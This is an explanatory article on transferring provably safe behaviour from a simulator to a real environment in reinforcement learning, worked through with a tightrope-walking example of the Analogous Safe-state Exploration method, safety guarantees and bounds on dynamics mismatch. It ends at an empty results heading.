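# Transferring safe behaviour from a practice environment to a real one: state-action analogies and bounds on how far the dynamics differ

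## Learning by trial and error, practice environments and two meanings of "safe"

A machine that learns by trial and error improves by making errors, and in a car or a hospital a single error can kill someone. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) introduces this problem with the example of Philippe Petit's 1974 tightrope walk between the towers of the World Trade Center. A tightrope walker preparing for such a crossing first practises on a similar rope a few feet off the ground, where a fall does no real damage.

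In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent tries actions, receives a numerical score for each, and changes its behaviour to score higher. Its designers usually let it make its early mistakes in a *practice environment*, most often a computer simulation, and only later put it to work in the *real environment*, where mistakes do harm. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, give two reasons for this. An agent in a simulator can try harmful behaviour without harming anyone, whereas in the real environment it would have to enter harmful states to learn to avoid them. Simulated experience is also often orders of magnitude cheaper and faster to gather.

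The practice environment never matches the real one exactly. Most robot simulators treat limbs as perfectly rigid, simplify friction and leave out the drop in battery voltage under load, as Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*. Researchers call this mismatch the *sim-to-real gap*. Training can even produce behaviour that scores well only because the simulator is wrong. Engineers have developed ways to cope with the gap, such as training on many randomly varied simulators (domain randomization). These methods usually work well, but they don't guarantee safety in the real environment. A guarantee requires definite knowledge of how the two environments differ and a definition of "safe".

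### The parts of a decision problem

Researchers describe such a task as a *Markov decision process*, M = ⟨S, A, R, T, γ⟩. S is the set of *states* s, the situations the agent can be in. For the walker, a state might record which rope the walker is on, the position along it and how steady the walker's balance is. A is the set of *actions* a, such as stepping forward or turning back. A state and an action available in it form a *state-action pair* (s, a). The *dynamics* T give the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

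The *reward* R(s, a) is the score for one step. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so that a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its face value. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its worth. A *policy* π is a rule that picks an action in each state, and its *value* V^π(s) is the total discounted reward it earns on average from state s onwards:

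V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s.

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99. The agent starts without knowing T and looks for a policy with a high value.

### Why the first step needs prior knowledge

Suppose an agent must choose between two actions it has never tried. In one possible world the left one is fatal and the right one harmless; in another the reverse is true. The agent has no data to tell the two worlds apart, so any rule it follows, even tossing a coin, carries at least a 50% chance of death in one of them. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) call the problem "hopeless" for an agent that can learn only by trying things.

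Standing still helps only if somebody already knows that it is safe, and even then the agent may not be able to learn anything. In the setting of *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), the agent can always abstain without penalty, but if every situation is far from what it learned before, it has no safe way to find out where acting would be better than abstaining. The prior knowledge therefore has to be relevant to the situations the agent will meet. Roderick and colleagues give their agent a starting set of state-action pairs that are certain to be safe, along with information about how similar different pairs are.

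Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids this difficulty by assuming *ergodicity*, which means that from any state, some policy leads to any other state. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) informally describe this as a world in which every mistake can eventually be forgiven. Common exploration methods have an agent sometimes act at random, or treat whatever it has not tried as promising, which is reasonable under this assumption. A helicopter that can crash violates it. Moldovan and Abbeel describe how a novice pilot of a model helicopter instead spins up the blades until the machine barely lifts, sets it down again, and stays low enough to land safely if the power is cut.

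*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that, without ergodicity, thorough exploration can end badly. If an agent explores enough to become optimal in the long run in any environment a computer could simulate, then with probability 1 it ends up either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning permanently unable to reach the states in which it would be destroyed. The proof assumes that no course of action earns close to the maximum reward forever. An agent that doesn't aim to become optimal in every such environment can avoid this outcome, and the paper proposes one that leaves the exploring to a mentor.

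A practice environment is another way to supply the missing knowledge, since ergodicity can hold there even when it fails outside. A simulated helicopter, for example, restarts after every crash. Plaut and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because a sufficiently general agent will eventually meet a situation that the laboratory did not contain. Their objection seems right about practice alone, but it is weaker when someone can say which practice situation corresponds to which real one and how much the two can differ.

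### Never unsafe, or safe on average

"Safe" can refer to two different guarantees, and Roderick and colleagues want the stronger one. In their set-up, rewards run from −1 to 1, and a negative reward marks a dangerous state-action pair. The designer picks a small number δ, and the agent must, with probability at least 1 − δ, keep R(sₜ, aₜ) ≥ 0 at every step t. This *never-unsafe guarantee* covers an endless run, including the learning as well as the finished policy. An agent that knows which pairs have negative rewards can still break the guarantee, because an earlier action can make danger unavoidable. A walker who has just lost balance has not yet fallen, but may have no action left that prevents the fall.

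The weaker promise belongs to the *constrained Markov decision process*, which adds a second score, the cost c(s, a), for the harm done in a step. Sum the costs over a run, with a discount factor if wanted, and average over all the runs that policy π could produce. Call the result J_C(π). The designer fixes a *cost limit* ℓ, and the policy counts as safe if

J_C(π) ≤ ℓ.

Tangri and Calliess use this *expected-cost guarantee*. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) ranks it among the most popular of the seven formulations it compares. It is popular largely because costs add up exactly as rewards do, so methods for rewards can also be applied to costs.

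However, two policies can meet the same limit on expected cost and differ widely in how often they are unsafe. Suppose each harmful step costs 1, there is no discounting, and the limit ℓ is 1. One policy takes a single harmful step on every run. Another takes none on 99 runs out of 100 and a hundred on the remaining run. Both have an expected cost of 1, so both meet the limit, but the first breaks the never-unsafe promise on every run and the second on 1% of runs.

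Wachi and colleagues relate the two promises using the fact that the chance of a run containing any unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps. A cost limit of 0.01 in the example would therefore keep at least 99% of runs free of unsafe steps. It would also reject the second policy, which already meets that standard, so the cost version is stricter than necessary.

Discounting weakens the link between a cost constraint and the share of unsafe runs, because it gives late harm little weight. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, derive a formula for how much the guarantee weakens. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and runs of 500 steps, an unsafe step at the end counts less than a hundredth as much as one at the start. A constraint meant to hold the share of runs with any unsafe step to 1% then guarantees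 only that it stays below about 30%. A tighter cost limit restores the 1% guarantee. They still used the cost constraint in their robot experiments, because constraining whole runs directly tended to stall learning.

Another difference is when safety is guaranteed. Roderick and colleagues complain that constrained methods guarantee it only after training. That is no longer true of all of them, since Mestres and colleagues prove a bound on constraint violations throughout training, though they acknowledge that their experiments do not meet some of its assumptions.

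A third phrase, "safe with high probability at each step", sounds like the never-unsafe guarantee and is far weaker. The chance of getting through a whole run is the product of the chances of getting through each step, given survival so far. If every step carries a risk of 0.1%, the chance of surviving 5,000 steps is

0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0067,

so failure is 99.3% likely. And 5,000 steps need not be long. The drone policy that Mestres and colleagues trained issues a command 100 times a second and gets through 5,000 steps in 50 seconds of flight. Holding the total risk to 1% over that stretch would take a risk of about two in a million per step. Over an endless run, no constant risk per step is small enough.

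### How a small difference in dynamics grows

Any promise that carries over from practice to reality needs a measure of how far the two differ. Take a single step on each rope, with three possible outcomes and invented probabilities:

| Outcome | Practice rope | Real rope | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Wobble | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Fall | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

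The *L1 distance* between the two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences, here 0.10. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 2, for distributions with no outcome in common. The *total variation distance* is half of that, here 0.05, and runs from 0 to 1. It is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Here 0.05 leaves "steady", with 0.02 going to "wobble" and 0.03 to "fall". Neither distance takes account of which outcomes are bad. In the example, the total variation distance is only 0.05 even though falls become two and a half times as likely.

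Now follow one policy in both environments. Let the rewards be the same in both and lie between 0 and 1, and let the total variation distance between the next-state distributions be at most ε at every state-action pair. Write P and V for the next-state probabilities and the value under the policy in the real environment, and P̂ and V̂ for the same things in practice. A value is one step's reward plus γ times the average value of the next state, so the reward cancels in the difference:

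V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ P(s′)V(s′) − γ Σ P̂(s′)V̂(s′)

= γ Σ [P(s′) − P̂(s′)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)].

The first sum comes from moving at most ε of probability between states whose values differ by at most 1/(1 − γ), so it is no larger than ε/(1 − γ). The second is an average of value differences, and so no larger than D, the biggest such difference at any state. Hence D ≤ γε/(1 − γ) + γD, and therefore

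D ≤ γε/(1 − γ)².

This is the *simulation lemma*, which Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace to Kearns and Singh (2002). One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects how much a single wrong transition can lower the value, and the other reflects the number of steps on which one can occur. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.99 × 0.001 / 0.0001 = 9.9 on a scale with a maximum of 100, so a discrepancy of 0.1% per step can shift the value by nearly a tenth of the scale.

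The classical bound is somewhat pessimistic because it adds another ε of misplaced probability at every step, even after all the probability has been misplaced. At ε = 0.02 it comes to 198, which is meaningless on a scale of 100. Lobel and Parr found the exact worst case, 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)), which is about 66 at ε = 0.02. At ε = 0.001 the exact value is 9.0 and the classical bound is 9.9, so better analysis gains little when ε is small.

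The condition on ε is demanding because it must hold at every state-action pair. Aljalbout and colleagues instead define the dynamics gap as an average over the pairs that occur in the real environment. That average can be small even when the error is large at some rarely visited pair, and a policy that training has fitted to the simulator's errors may lead directly to that pair.

The same derivation works for costs between 0 and 1, so a designer can get the expected-cost guarantee by training against a practice limit that is lower than ℓ by γε/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, a real cost limit of 25 becomes a practice limit of 15.1. A real limit of 5 would become −4.9, which no policy could meet because costs are never negative. The designer would then need a more accurate simulator. With ε = 0.0001, the practice limit would be a workable 4.01.

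Such an allowance cannot preserve the guarantee that the policy is never unsafe, and the example Lobel and Parr use to show that their bound is exact also shows why. It has two states, one that gives a reward of 1 at every step and one that gives 0 forever. The first can represent a walker on a rope and the second a walker on the ground. The walker never falls from the practice rope, but falls from the real one with probability 0.001 at each step. The policy has a value of 100 in practice and about 91 in reality, a loss that a designer could allow for. Over 5,000 steps, however, the probability of falling from the real rope is 99.3%. To rule out a fall, the designer would have to know which outcomes are possible on the real rope, because dynamics that differ by only 0.001 can include a fall that never happens in practice.

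## The tightrope case: an analogy between state-action pairs and a bound on their difference

In Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), a method by Roderick and colleagues, the designer gives the agent a mapping that matches outcomes on one rope to outcomes on the other, a bound on how much the probabilities of matched outcomes can differ, and a minimum probability for any possible outcome. The agent works out from its own practice what can happen on the real rope, so the designer does not have to list it.

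Both ropes belong to the same decision process. A state is (prac, x) when the walker is on the practice rope and (real, x) when the walker is on the real one, where x describes the walker's position and balance. The walker can climb down from one rope and walk over to the other, so practice and performance are parts of a single run, and the never-unsafe guarantee has to cover both.

### Matching the outcomes

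Take a state-action pair (s, a) that the agent wants to know about, such as a step on the real rope, and a pair (s̃, ã) that it can try safely, such as the same step on the practice rope. For every next state s′ that might follow (s, a), the *analogy mapping* α gives the corresponding next state α(s′) after (s̃, ã). The *dynamics bound* Δ is a number between 0 and 2 for which

Σ |T(s, a, s′) − T(s̃, ã, α(s′))| ≤ Δ,

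where the sum runs over all states s′. This notation is slightly shortened. The full α also takes the two pairs as inputs, since the counterpart of an outcome depends on them, and Δ is a separate number for every two pairs. The left side is the L1 distance from the previous section, computed after α has relabelled the outcomes.

Without the relabelling the distance would be useless here. Suppose a careful step leaves the walker steady 70% of the time and wobbling 30% of the time, on either rope:

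| Next state | Step on the practice rope | Step on the real rope | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (prac, steady) | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| (prac, wobble) | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| (real, steady) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| (real, wobble) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The differences add up to 2, the largest possible distance, even though the ropes behave identically, because a step on the practice rope always ends on the practice rope and so shares no outcomes with a step on the real one. If α matches (real, steady) with (prac, steady) and (real, wobble) with (prac, wobble), each matched pair of outcomes has equal probabilities, so the sum is 0 and the designer can correctly set Δ = 0.

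An analogy can also match steps on the same rope. A step at the three-metre mark resembles a step at the seven-metre mark if α shifts every position by four metres. Leaning left resembles leaning right if α swaps the two sides, and in that case the matched actions differ as well as the matched states. Some earlier methods for safe exploration assumed smoothness, meaning that states close together behave alike, whereas an analogy can link two ropes that are far apart. Roderick and colleagues count strong smoothness assumptions among the limits of that earlier work, along with the requirement that the dynamics be known beforehand or deterministic.

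A designer who doesn't know how two pairs compare can set Δ = 2, which is always a valid bound but gives the agent no information. A clumsy mapping is also harmless as long as Δ is a valid bound. If the designer matched a fall on the real rope with a wobble on the practice rope and vice versa, the distance in the example would be 0.6. A valid Δ would have to be at least that large, so the agent could learn little from practice.

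A Δ that is too small is dangerous. Suppose wind never reaches the practice rope but blows the walker off the real one on one step in five. If the designer has declared Δ = 0, no amount of practice will reveal the error to the agent.

### What the analogy leaves out

The mapping and the bound concern only the dynamics, so matched states can differ in how dangerous they are. A fall from the practice rope ends on the grass and a fall from the real one kills the walker, but (prac, fallen) and (real, fallen) are still counterparts, and Δ can be 0 if falls are equally common on both ropes.

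ASE therefore requires the agent to know from the start which state-action pairs are immediately dangerous, but the agent has to learn which others can lead to them. This split is sensible because the walker can safely count falls from a rope a few feet above the ground but cannot test whether a fall from the real rope is fatal.

Running along the practice rope counts as safe under the guarantee even if the walker keeps falling off, so the agent cannot conclude that a step is safe on the real rope because it was safe on the practice rope. Instead, the agent transfers the probability of a fall and combines it with what it already knows about falls from the real rope. This is why harmless accidents in practice are useful data.

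### Carrying the counts across

The agent tries the practice pair n times and records how often each next state follows. The recorded frequencies estimate the true probabilities, and the agent needs to know how far off they might be. ASE uses a *confidence interval*, a range around the estimate that contains the truth with a stated probability. With probability at least 1 − δ_T, the L1 distance between the frequencies and the true probabilities is less than

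ε_T = √( 2[ln(2^|S| − 2) − ln δ_T] / n ),

where |S| is the number of states and ln is the natural logarithm. This ε_T is the interval's *width*. Quadrupling the number of trials halves it.

Weissman and colleagues proved the underlying inequality in 2003, and *Concentration Inequalities for Multinoulli Random Variables* (2020) restates it. The term 2^|S| − 2 arises because L1 distance is always twice the largest error in the probability of any group of outcomes, such as "wobble or fall". |S| states form 2^|S| groups. Two of these, the empty group and the group of all states, have probabilities 0 and 1, so their estimates cannot be wrong. For each of the others, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the chance of the frequency exceeding the probability by ε_T/2 or more is at most e^(−nε_T²/2). Multiplying this by the 2^|S| − 2 remaining groups, setting the product equal to δ_T, and solving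 gives ε_T.

The agent now has two distances. The real probabilities lie within Δ of the practice probabilities, once α has matched up the outcomes, and the practice probabilities lie within ε_T of the recorded frequencies. The distance from the real probabilities to the recorded frequencies can be no greater than the sum:

ε_T + Δ.

So the agent relabels the practice frequencies, copies them to the real pair, and gives them an interval of width ε_T + Δ, even though it has never taken the real step.

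More practice shrinks ε_T but doesn't change Δ. For example, with |S| = 20, δ_T = 10⁻⁶ and Δ = 0.05, about 5,540 practice trials bring ε_T down to 0.1, which gives the real pair a width of 0.15. No amount of practice could bring that width down to 0.05. Trials of the real pair itself can shrink the width toward 0, because the distance from a pair to itself is 0. ASE uses whichever source gives the narrowest interval for each pair, so once the agent may take the real step, its own experience of that step eventually replaces the estimate from practice, in this example after about 2,460 real trials.

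δ_T is the chance that a single interval does not contain the true value, and it must be far smaller than the δ the designer will accept for the whole run. Twenty states with three actions each make 60 state-action pairs. If the agent recalculates an interval for each pair after every one of 5,000 trials, it relies on 300,000 intervals, and with δ_T = 10⁻⁶ the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 30%. Reducing δ_T to 10⁻¹² remedies this and increases the number of trials in the example by only about half, because δ_T enters the formula through a logarithm.

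ASE takes this interval from *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (Strehl and Littman, 2008). The agent in that paper acts as though the most favourable dynamics inside the interval were the true ones, so it tries whatever might turn out well. This is an efficient way to learn, but it gives no protection against a fall. ASE also acts optimistically when choosing where to go, but it uses the interval a second time to find out which outcomes are possible.

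### Which outcomes are possible

An interval alone cannot show that a step will never cause a fall. If the true risk of falling were 0.0006 per step, the walker would still complete 5,000 practice steps without a fall about one time in twenty. A longer record without falls would rule out that risk, but no finite record can rule out every smaller one.

ASE gets around this with a known *minimum transition probability* τ. Every transition probability is either 0 or at least τ, so the agent only has to distinguish 0 from τ, rather than from a very small probability. A narrow enough interval can do that.

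"Narrow enough" means that ε_T + Δ is below τ/2. If τ = 0.2, the total width must be below 0.1, so each copied frequency differs from the true probability by less than 0.1. An outcome that can happen on the real rope has a true probability of at least 0.2, so its copied frequency must be above 0.1, while an impossible outcome has a true probability of 0, so its copied frequency must be below 0.1. The agent can therefore find the exact set of possible outcomes by checking whether the copied frequency of each next state is above or below 0.1.

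Suppose the careful step left the walker steady in 70% of the practice trials and wobbling in 30%, with no falls. The probability that the step leads to a fall on the real rope is then less than 0.1, and since no outcome has a probability strictly between 0 and 0.2, it must be 0. Suppose also that running ended in a fall in 24% of the practice trials. A fall must then be possible when running on the real rope too, so the agent will not run there. The agent can't yet add the careful step to its safe set, because a wobble on the real rope might leave no safe way to continue. It first has to examine the actions available after a wobble in the same way.

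Setting τ = 0.2 also excludes the previous section's real rope, which had a 0.001 risk of a fall per step, because any possible fall must then have a probability of at least 0.2. If a fall is possible on the real rope but the matching fall is impossible on the practice rope, that outcome alone adds at least τ to the L1 distance. So if the true difference is below τ, everything that can happen on the real rope has a possible counterpart on the practice rope.

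In fact the guarantee holds up to 2τ, provided that α matches the outcomes one to one. If a fall has probability at least 0.2 on the real rope and zero on the practice rope, the other outcomes must together be at least 0.2 less likely on the real rope, because the probabilities on each rope add up to 1. The fall and the other outcomes each add at least 0.2 to the distance, so it is at least 0.4.

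### How much practice the test requires

Give each rope ten states, so that |S| = 20, and keep δ_T = 10⁻⁶ and τ = 0.2. The numerator under the square root is

2[ln(2²⁰ − 2) − ln 10⁻⁶] ≈ 2[13.863 + 13.816] ≈ 55.36.

For the total width to be below 0.1, ε_T must be below 0.1 − Δ, and the number of trials must satisfy

n > 55.36 / (0.1 − Δ)².

| Dynamics bound Δ | Width left for ε_T | Practice trials of one state-action pair |
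|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | about 5,540 |
| 0.02 | 0.08 | about 8,650 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | about 22,100 |
| 0.08 | 0.02 | about 138,000 |
| 0.09 | 0.01 | about 554,000 |
| 0.10 or more | none | no number is enough |

The bound Δ is subtracted from the permitted width before practice begins, and the number of trials needed grows with the inverse square of the width that remains. A Δ of 0.05, half the permitted width, therefore quadruples the number of trials. The formal guarantee for ASE requires Δ to be at most τ/4, which is also 0.05 here, so a designer who meets that condition avoids the part of the table where the number of trials rises fastest.

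More states also require more trials. With 200 states instead of 20 and Δ = 0, each pair needs about 30,500 trials. *Concentration Inequalities for Multinoulli Random Variables* includes a simpler version of the inequality that replaces the numerator with 2|S| ln(2/δ_T), but with 20 states it would require about 58,000 trials, compared with 5,540 for the sharper version.

The two ropes in the previous section's table would fail the test badly, even though the same three outcomes are possible on both. Their L1 distance is 0.10, so Δ is at least 0.10. A fall from the practice rope has a probability of 0.02, so τ is at most 0.02, and the total width would have to be below 0.01.

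The test is much stricter than it needs to be for finding the possible outcomes. When τ = 0.2 and Δ = 0.15, the table has no solution. But the true difference is below τ, so the two ropes must have exactly the same possible outcomes, and the agent only has to practise until it has seen them all. There are at most five, since each has a probability of at least 0.2. The chance that a particular outcome has not appeared after n trials is at most 0.8ⁿ, so after 70 trials the chance that any of the five is missing is below one in a million. Seventy trials are therefore enough, whereas the test requires 5,540 under the same assumptions even when Δ = 0.

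The test is stricter because ASE uses the same interval to establish safety and to find a high-value policy. Finding such a policy requires fairly accurate probabilities as well as a list of what can happen. A designer who cared mainly about safety could separate the two tasks and tolerate a larger Δ.

The difference matters most when accidents are rare. If the walker falls once in 1,000 steps, τ can be at most 0.001. The interval test then requires a Δ below 0.0005. Even with Δ = 0, it takes about 221 million trials of a single state-action pair, or seven years of continuous practice at one step per second. Seeing every possible outcome at least once, with the same confidence, would take about 16,800 steps, or less than five hours.

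## How the tightrope method explores, and its results in two test worlds

ASE plans a route to the goal and then practises the state-action pairs that route depends on. A single pair can take thousands of practice trials, so an agent that practised every pair first would spend much of its time on pairs it never needs.

The agent always keeps to a *safe set* of state-action pairs. No pair in the set is dangerous, and every possible outcome of every pair leads to a state where the set contains another action. An agent that starts in the set can therefore stay in it forever without danger. The designer provides the first safe set, which for the walker might contain everything on the practice rope and the walk between the two ropes. ASE enlarges the set as the agent gathers evidence.

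### Planning first, practising second

The agent plans with Strehl and Littman's method, model-based interval estimation (MBIE), which computes an optimistic value for each state,

V(s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γ · max over T′ of Σ T′(s′)V(s′) },

where T′ can be any set of next-state probabilities that the pair's confidence interval allows. The inner maximum is easy to find. If the interval has width w, the agent moves up to w/2 of the probability from the least valuable outcomes to the most valuable one.

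Suppose a step has left the walker steady in 70% of trials and wobbling in 30%, w is 0.2, and being steady is worth 90 and wobbling 80. The recorded frequencies give an average of 87. The agent shifts half of w, or 0.1, of the probability from wobbling to steady, which raises the average it plans with to 88. For an action with no evidence, w is 2, so the agent plans as if the best outcome were certain.

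ASE uses this optimistic plan only to decide which steps are worth investigating. The agent lists every state-action pair it might need while following the plan, including those it would need only after bad luck, and checks whether each pair is in the safe set. "Route" here means this list, so a route usually has branches.

The result of the check determines which of three policies the agent uses:

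| Situation | Policy | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| The whole route is in the safe set and the agent is on it | Goal | Follows the route |
| The whole route is in the safe set but the agent is somewhere else | Switch | Travels through the safe set until it joins the route |
| Part of the route is outside the safe set | Explore | Goes to a useful practice pair inside the safe set and tries it |

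All three policies choose only actions in the safe set. The agent needs the switch policy because it can still be far from the route when it finishes the practice that proves the route is safe.

The agent sets off along a route only once every step is proved safe. It could safely walk as far as the first unproved step, but it would have to stop there, and the evidence it needs to continue may be back where it started. Roderick and colleagues' poster summarising the algorithm gives the same order: plan, practise for the steps along the plan, plan again if some turn out to be unsafe, and execute the plan once all are in the safe set.

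### Choosing what to practise

When part of the route has not been proved safe, the agent looks for the steps where the route leaves the safe set. Each of these steps starts from a state the agent can already reach safely, but is not itself in the set. For the walker, the first such step is from the platform onto the real rope. If the practice rope has a matching step, the agent can practise it there and carry the results over to the real step as an interval.

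Proving the step safe also requires information about what could follow it, so ASE searches outward from that step, layer by layer. It checks the actions available after each possible outcome, then the actions available after those, and so on. It stops at the first layer containing a state-action pair that it can still learn about from an analogous pair in the safe set, and practises that analogous pair.

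If the agent has learned everything it can from its analogies about what lies beyond a step and still cannot prove the step safe, it treats the step as unsafe and plans a new route without it, even though the step may be harmless. If the designer supplies few analogies, or very loose ones, the agent will give up on good routes, but it won't be dangerous.

An agent that searches near its route does less unnecessary exploration than one that expands the safe set in every direction. A walker who wants to cross between two towers doesn't need to find out whether a third rope, leading somewhere else, is safe. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on robots, uses the same idea. Its agent already knows the transition probabilities but doesn't know which states are safe, whereas the agent in ASE knows what is dangerous and has to learn the dynamics. The agent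 in *Safe Stochastic Explorer* estimates a danger score for every state, with an upper and a lower bound, and assumes that nearby states have similar scores.

The agent then keeps one set of states that are safe even if the upper bound is correct, and a second set that would be safe if the lower bound were correct. From the states only in the second set, it picks those that look closest to its goal. It can't visit them yet, so it takes measurements at uncertain states in the first set that are near enough to them to be informative. Shinde and colleagues took this sampling strategy from GoOSE, an earlier algorithm that did not properly account for random transitions.

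In both methods, the agent uses optimistic assumptions to choose what to learn about and pessimistic ones to choose where it may go. If it is wrongly optimistic about an unproved step, it wastes some practice at worst.

### Why the agent has to prove a way back

Practice gives the agent a list of *candidates*, which are state-action pairs that are not dangerous and whose possible outcomes it now knows. A candidate joins the safe set only if it passes three checks.

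- **Reachability:** the agent can get to it from the current safe set using only safe pairs and other candidates.
- **Return:** from it, some possible series of outcomes leads back to the current safe set, again using only safe pairs and candidates.
- **Closure:** every one of its possible outcomes leaves the agent with a safe pair or another candidate to choose next.

Deleting one candidate can make another fail the checks, because the second may have relied on the first for its way back. ASE therefore repeats the checks until no more candidates are deleted, then adds all the remaining ones to the safe set together.

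Return may look too weak, because it only requires that the agent *could* get back. Combined with closure, however, it means that the agent will get back eventually if it keeps trying. Say that a way back of at most k steps exists from every surviving state. Each of those steps has the outcome the agent needs with probability at least τ, the minimum transition probability, so an attempt succeeds with probability at least τᵏ. If an attempt fails, closure ensures that the agent is still somewhere with a way back, and it can try again. The chance that it has not returned after j attempts is therefore at most

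(1 − τᵏ)ʲ,

which shrinks toward 0 as j grows. With τ = 0.2 and a way back of two steps, each attempt has at least a 4% chance of success, and the chance of failing 100 times in a row is below 2%. The bound is very pessimistic for long ways back, but it never stops shrinking.

Shinde and colleagues build their return test in nearly the same way. They keep a state if some action there has a positive chance of leading toward the safe set and no chance of leaving the states under consideration. They repeat this until the collection of kept states stops changing.

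Closure is enough to keep an agent out of danger forever, but the agent also needs a way back so that it doesn't get stuck on what Roderick and colleagues call a *safe island*. This is a region where the agent can stay out of danger indefinitely but which it has no proven way to leave. For example, the walker might slide down a cable to a platform halfway across. It is safe there, but the next stretch of rope is unlike anything it has practised. It will never finish the crossing, because it can't climb back up the cable to the practice rope, the only place where it could learn how.

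One version of the method in *Safe Stochastic Explorer* drops this protection, the return requirement, to handle continuous spaces, where explicit sets of states are hard to track. The agent still avoids unsafe states from moment to moment, but Shinde and colleagues no longer guarantee that it completes its task.

The drawback of the return check is that it rules out one-way trips. If the far tower had no way back to the practice rope, ASE would not send the walker there, even if the crossing and the tower were both provably safe and the tower offered the highest reward in the world. For some tasks this makes no sense, since a delivery drone that has reached its last destination may not need to go anywhere else. A designer can sometimes get around the problem by including a return route in the model, such as a lift down from the far tower and a walk across the plaza.

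Reachability deals with the opposite case, an island of safe states that the agent cannot safely get to. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) describes a method with a similar return rule, under which each plan must satisfy the constraints and end back in the safe set for every version of the dynamics still consistent with the data. The paper acknowledges that its agent cannot discover safe policies that are disconnected from the ones it already knows, because getting to them could require unsafe behaviour.

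ASE has the same limit, but analogies let the agent prove from a distance that some crossings are safe. An agent that extends its safe set only to neighbouring places will stop at the first dangerous strip, while one that has practised jumping may be able to show that it can jump over the strip and back.

### One pass on the two ropes

A small version of the tightrope world, with invented probabilities, illustrates the whole procedure. Each rope has five states: the near platform, the middle with the walker steady, the middle with the walker wobbling, the far platform, and fallen. The walker can walk from one rope's near platform to the other's.

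From a near platform, the walker can run the whole rope in one go or step carefully to the middle. In the middle, a steady walker can step to either platform, while a wobbling walker can only crouch. On a far platform, the walker can stay or step back to the middle. After a fall from the practice rope, it climbs back to the near platform, but after a fall from the real rope, every action is dangerous. The only reward is for staying on the far platform of the real rope.

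The two ropes behave identically, and the designer has correctly set Δ = 0 and τ = 0.2. Running ends in a fall 24% of the time. Stepping out from either platform leaves the walker steady 70% of the time and wobbling 30%. Crouching leaves it steady 80% of the time and wobbling 20%. The other actions always work. The walker doesn't know these probabilities at the start, but it does know which places each action could lead to, so it rules out reaching the far platform by crouching.

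With ten states and δ_T = 10⁻⁶, the test for possible outcomes takes about 4,150 practice trials of each state-action pair. The walker's first safe set covers the practice rope and the walk between the ropes.

The walker's first optimistic plan is to run, because running is the quickest way across and it has no evidence against it. Running is in the safe set only on the practice rope, so the walker practises there and falls in about a quarter of its attempts. After 4,150 attempts, it knows that running on the real rope can also end in a fall. Every action after such a fall is dangerous, so nothing the walker could learn later would make running safe. It rules out running and plans again.

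An agent that replanned after every trial would stop choosing to run much sooner. With γ = 0.99, the careful route's one extra step reduces the value by about 1%, so running looks better only while the agent's estimates allow a success rate above 99%. With a recorded success rate of 76%, they no longer allow this once w/2 is below 0.23, which takes only about 200 practice runs.

**Second plan.** The walker now plans to step out to the middle and then on to the far platform. The route leaves the safe set at the step out, so the walker practises stepping out and learns that it can end up steady or wobbling. It can't add the step yet, because it has no proven action for either situation. Searching outward, it finds three actions in the middle of the real rope, all of which have counterparts on the practice rope. It practises those too, and then checks its candidates:

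| Candidate on the real rope | Possible outcomes | Result of the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Step out from the near platform | Middle steady, middle wobbling | Added |
| Crouch while wobbling | Middle steady, middle wobbling | Added |
| Step back from the middle | Near platform | Added |
| Step on from the middle | Far platform | Deleted for now |

The first three support one another because a walker that steps out and wobbles can crouch until it is steady and then step back. The fourth fails the closure check because the walker hasn't yet proved any action on the far platform safe.

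**Extending the route.** The walker may now go out to the middle of the real rope and come back, but this earns no reward. The route now leaves the safe set at the step from the middle to the far platform. The next ring contains two actions, staying on the far platform and stepping out from it, and the walker practises both. The plan never uses the step out, but the walker needs it because the far platform would otherwise be a safe island. Once the walker has evidence for both actions, all the remaining candidates pass.

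The whole route is now in the safe set, including the crouch that the walker will need 30% of the time. The walker uses the switch policy to walk from the practice rope to the real one and the goal policy to cross. Before its first step on the real rope, it has practised seven pairs in a total of about 29,000 trials.

The walker has to take more steps than that, because some situations are hard to practise on purpose. It can crouch only when it is wobbling, and it has a 30% chance of wobbling each time it steps out from the near platform. Each wobble gives it 1.25 crouches on average, so if it practised only from that end, it would have to step out about 11,000 times to collect 4,150 crouches. To learn how to recover from a rare problem, an agent has to encounter it many times in an environment where it does no harm.

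### Results in two test worlds

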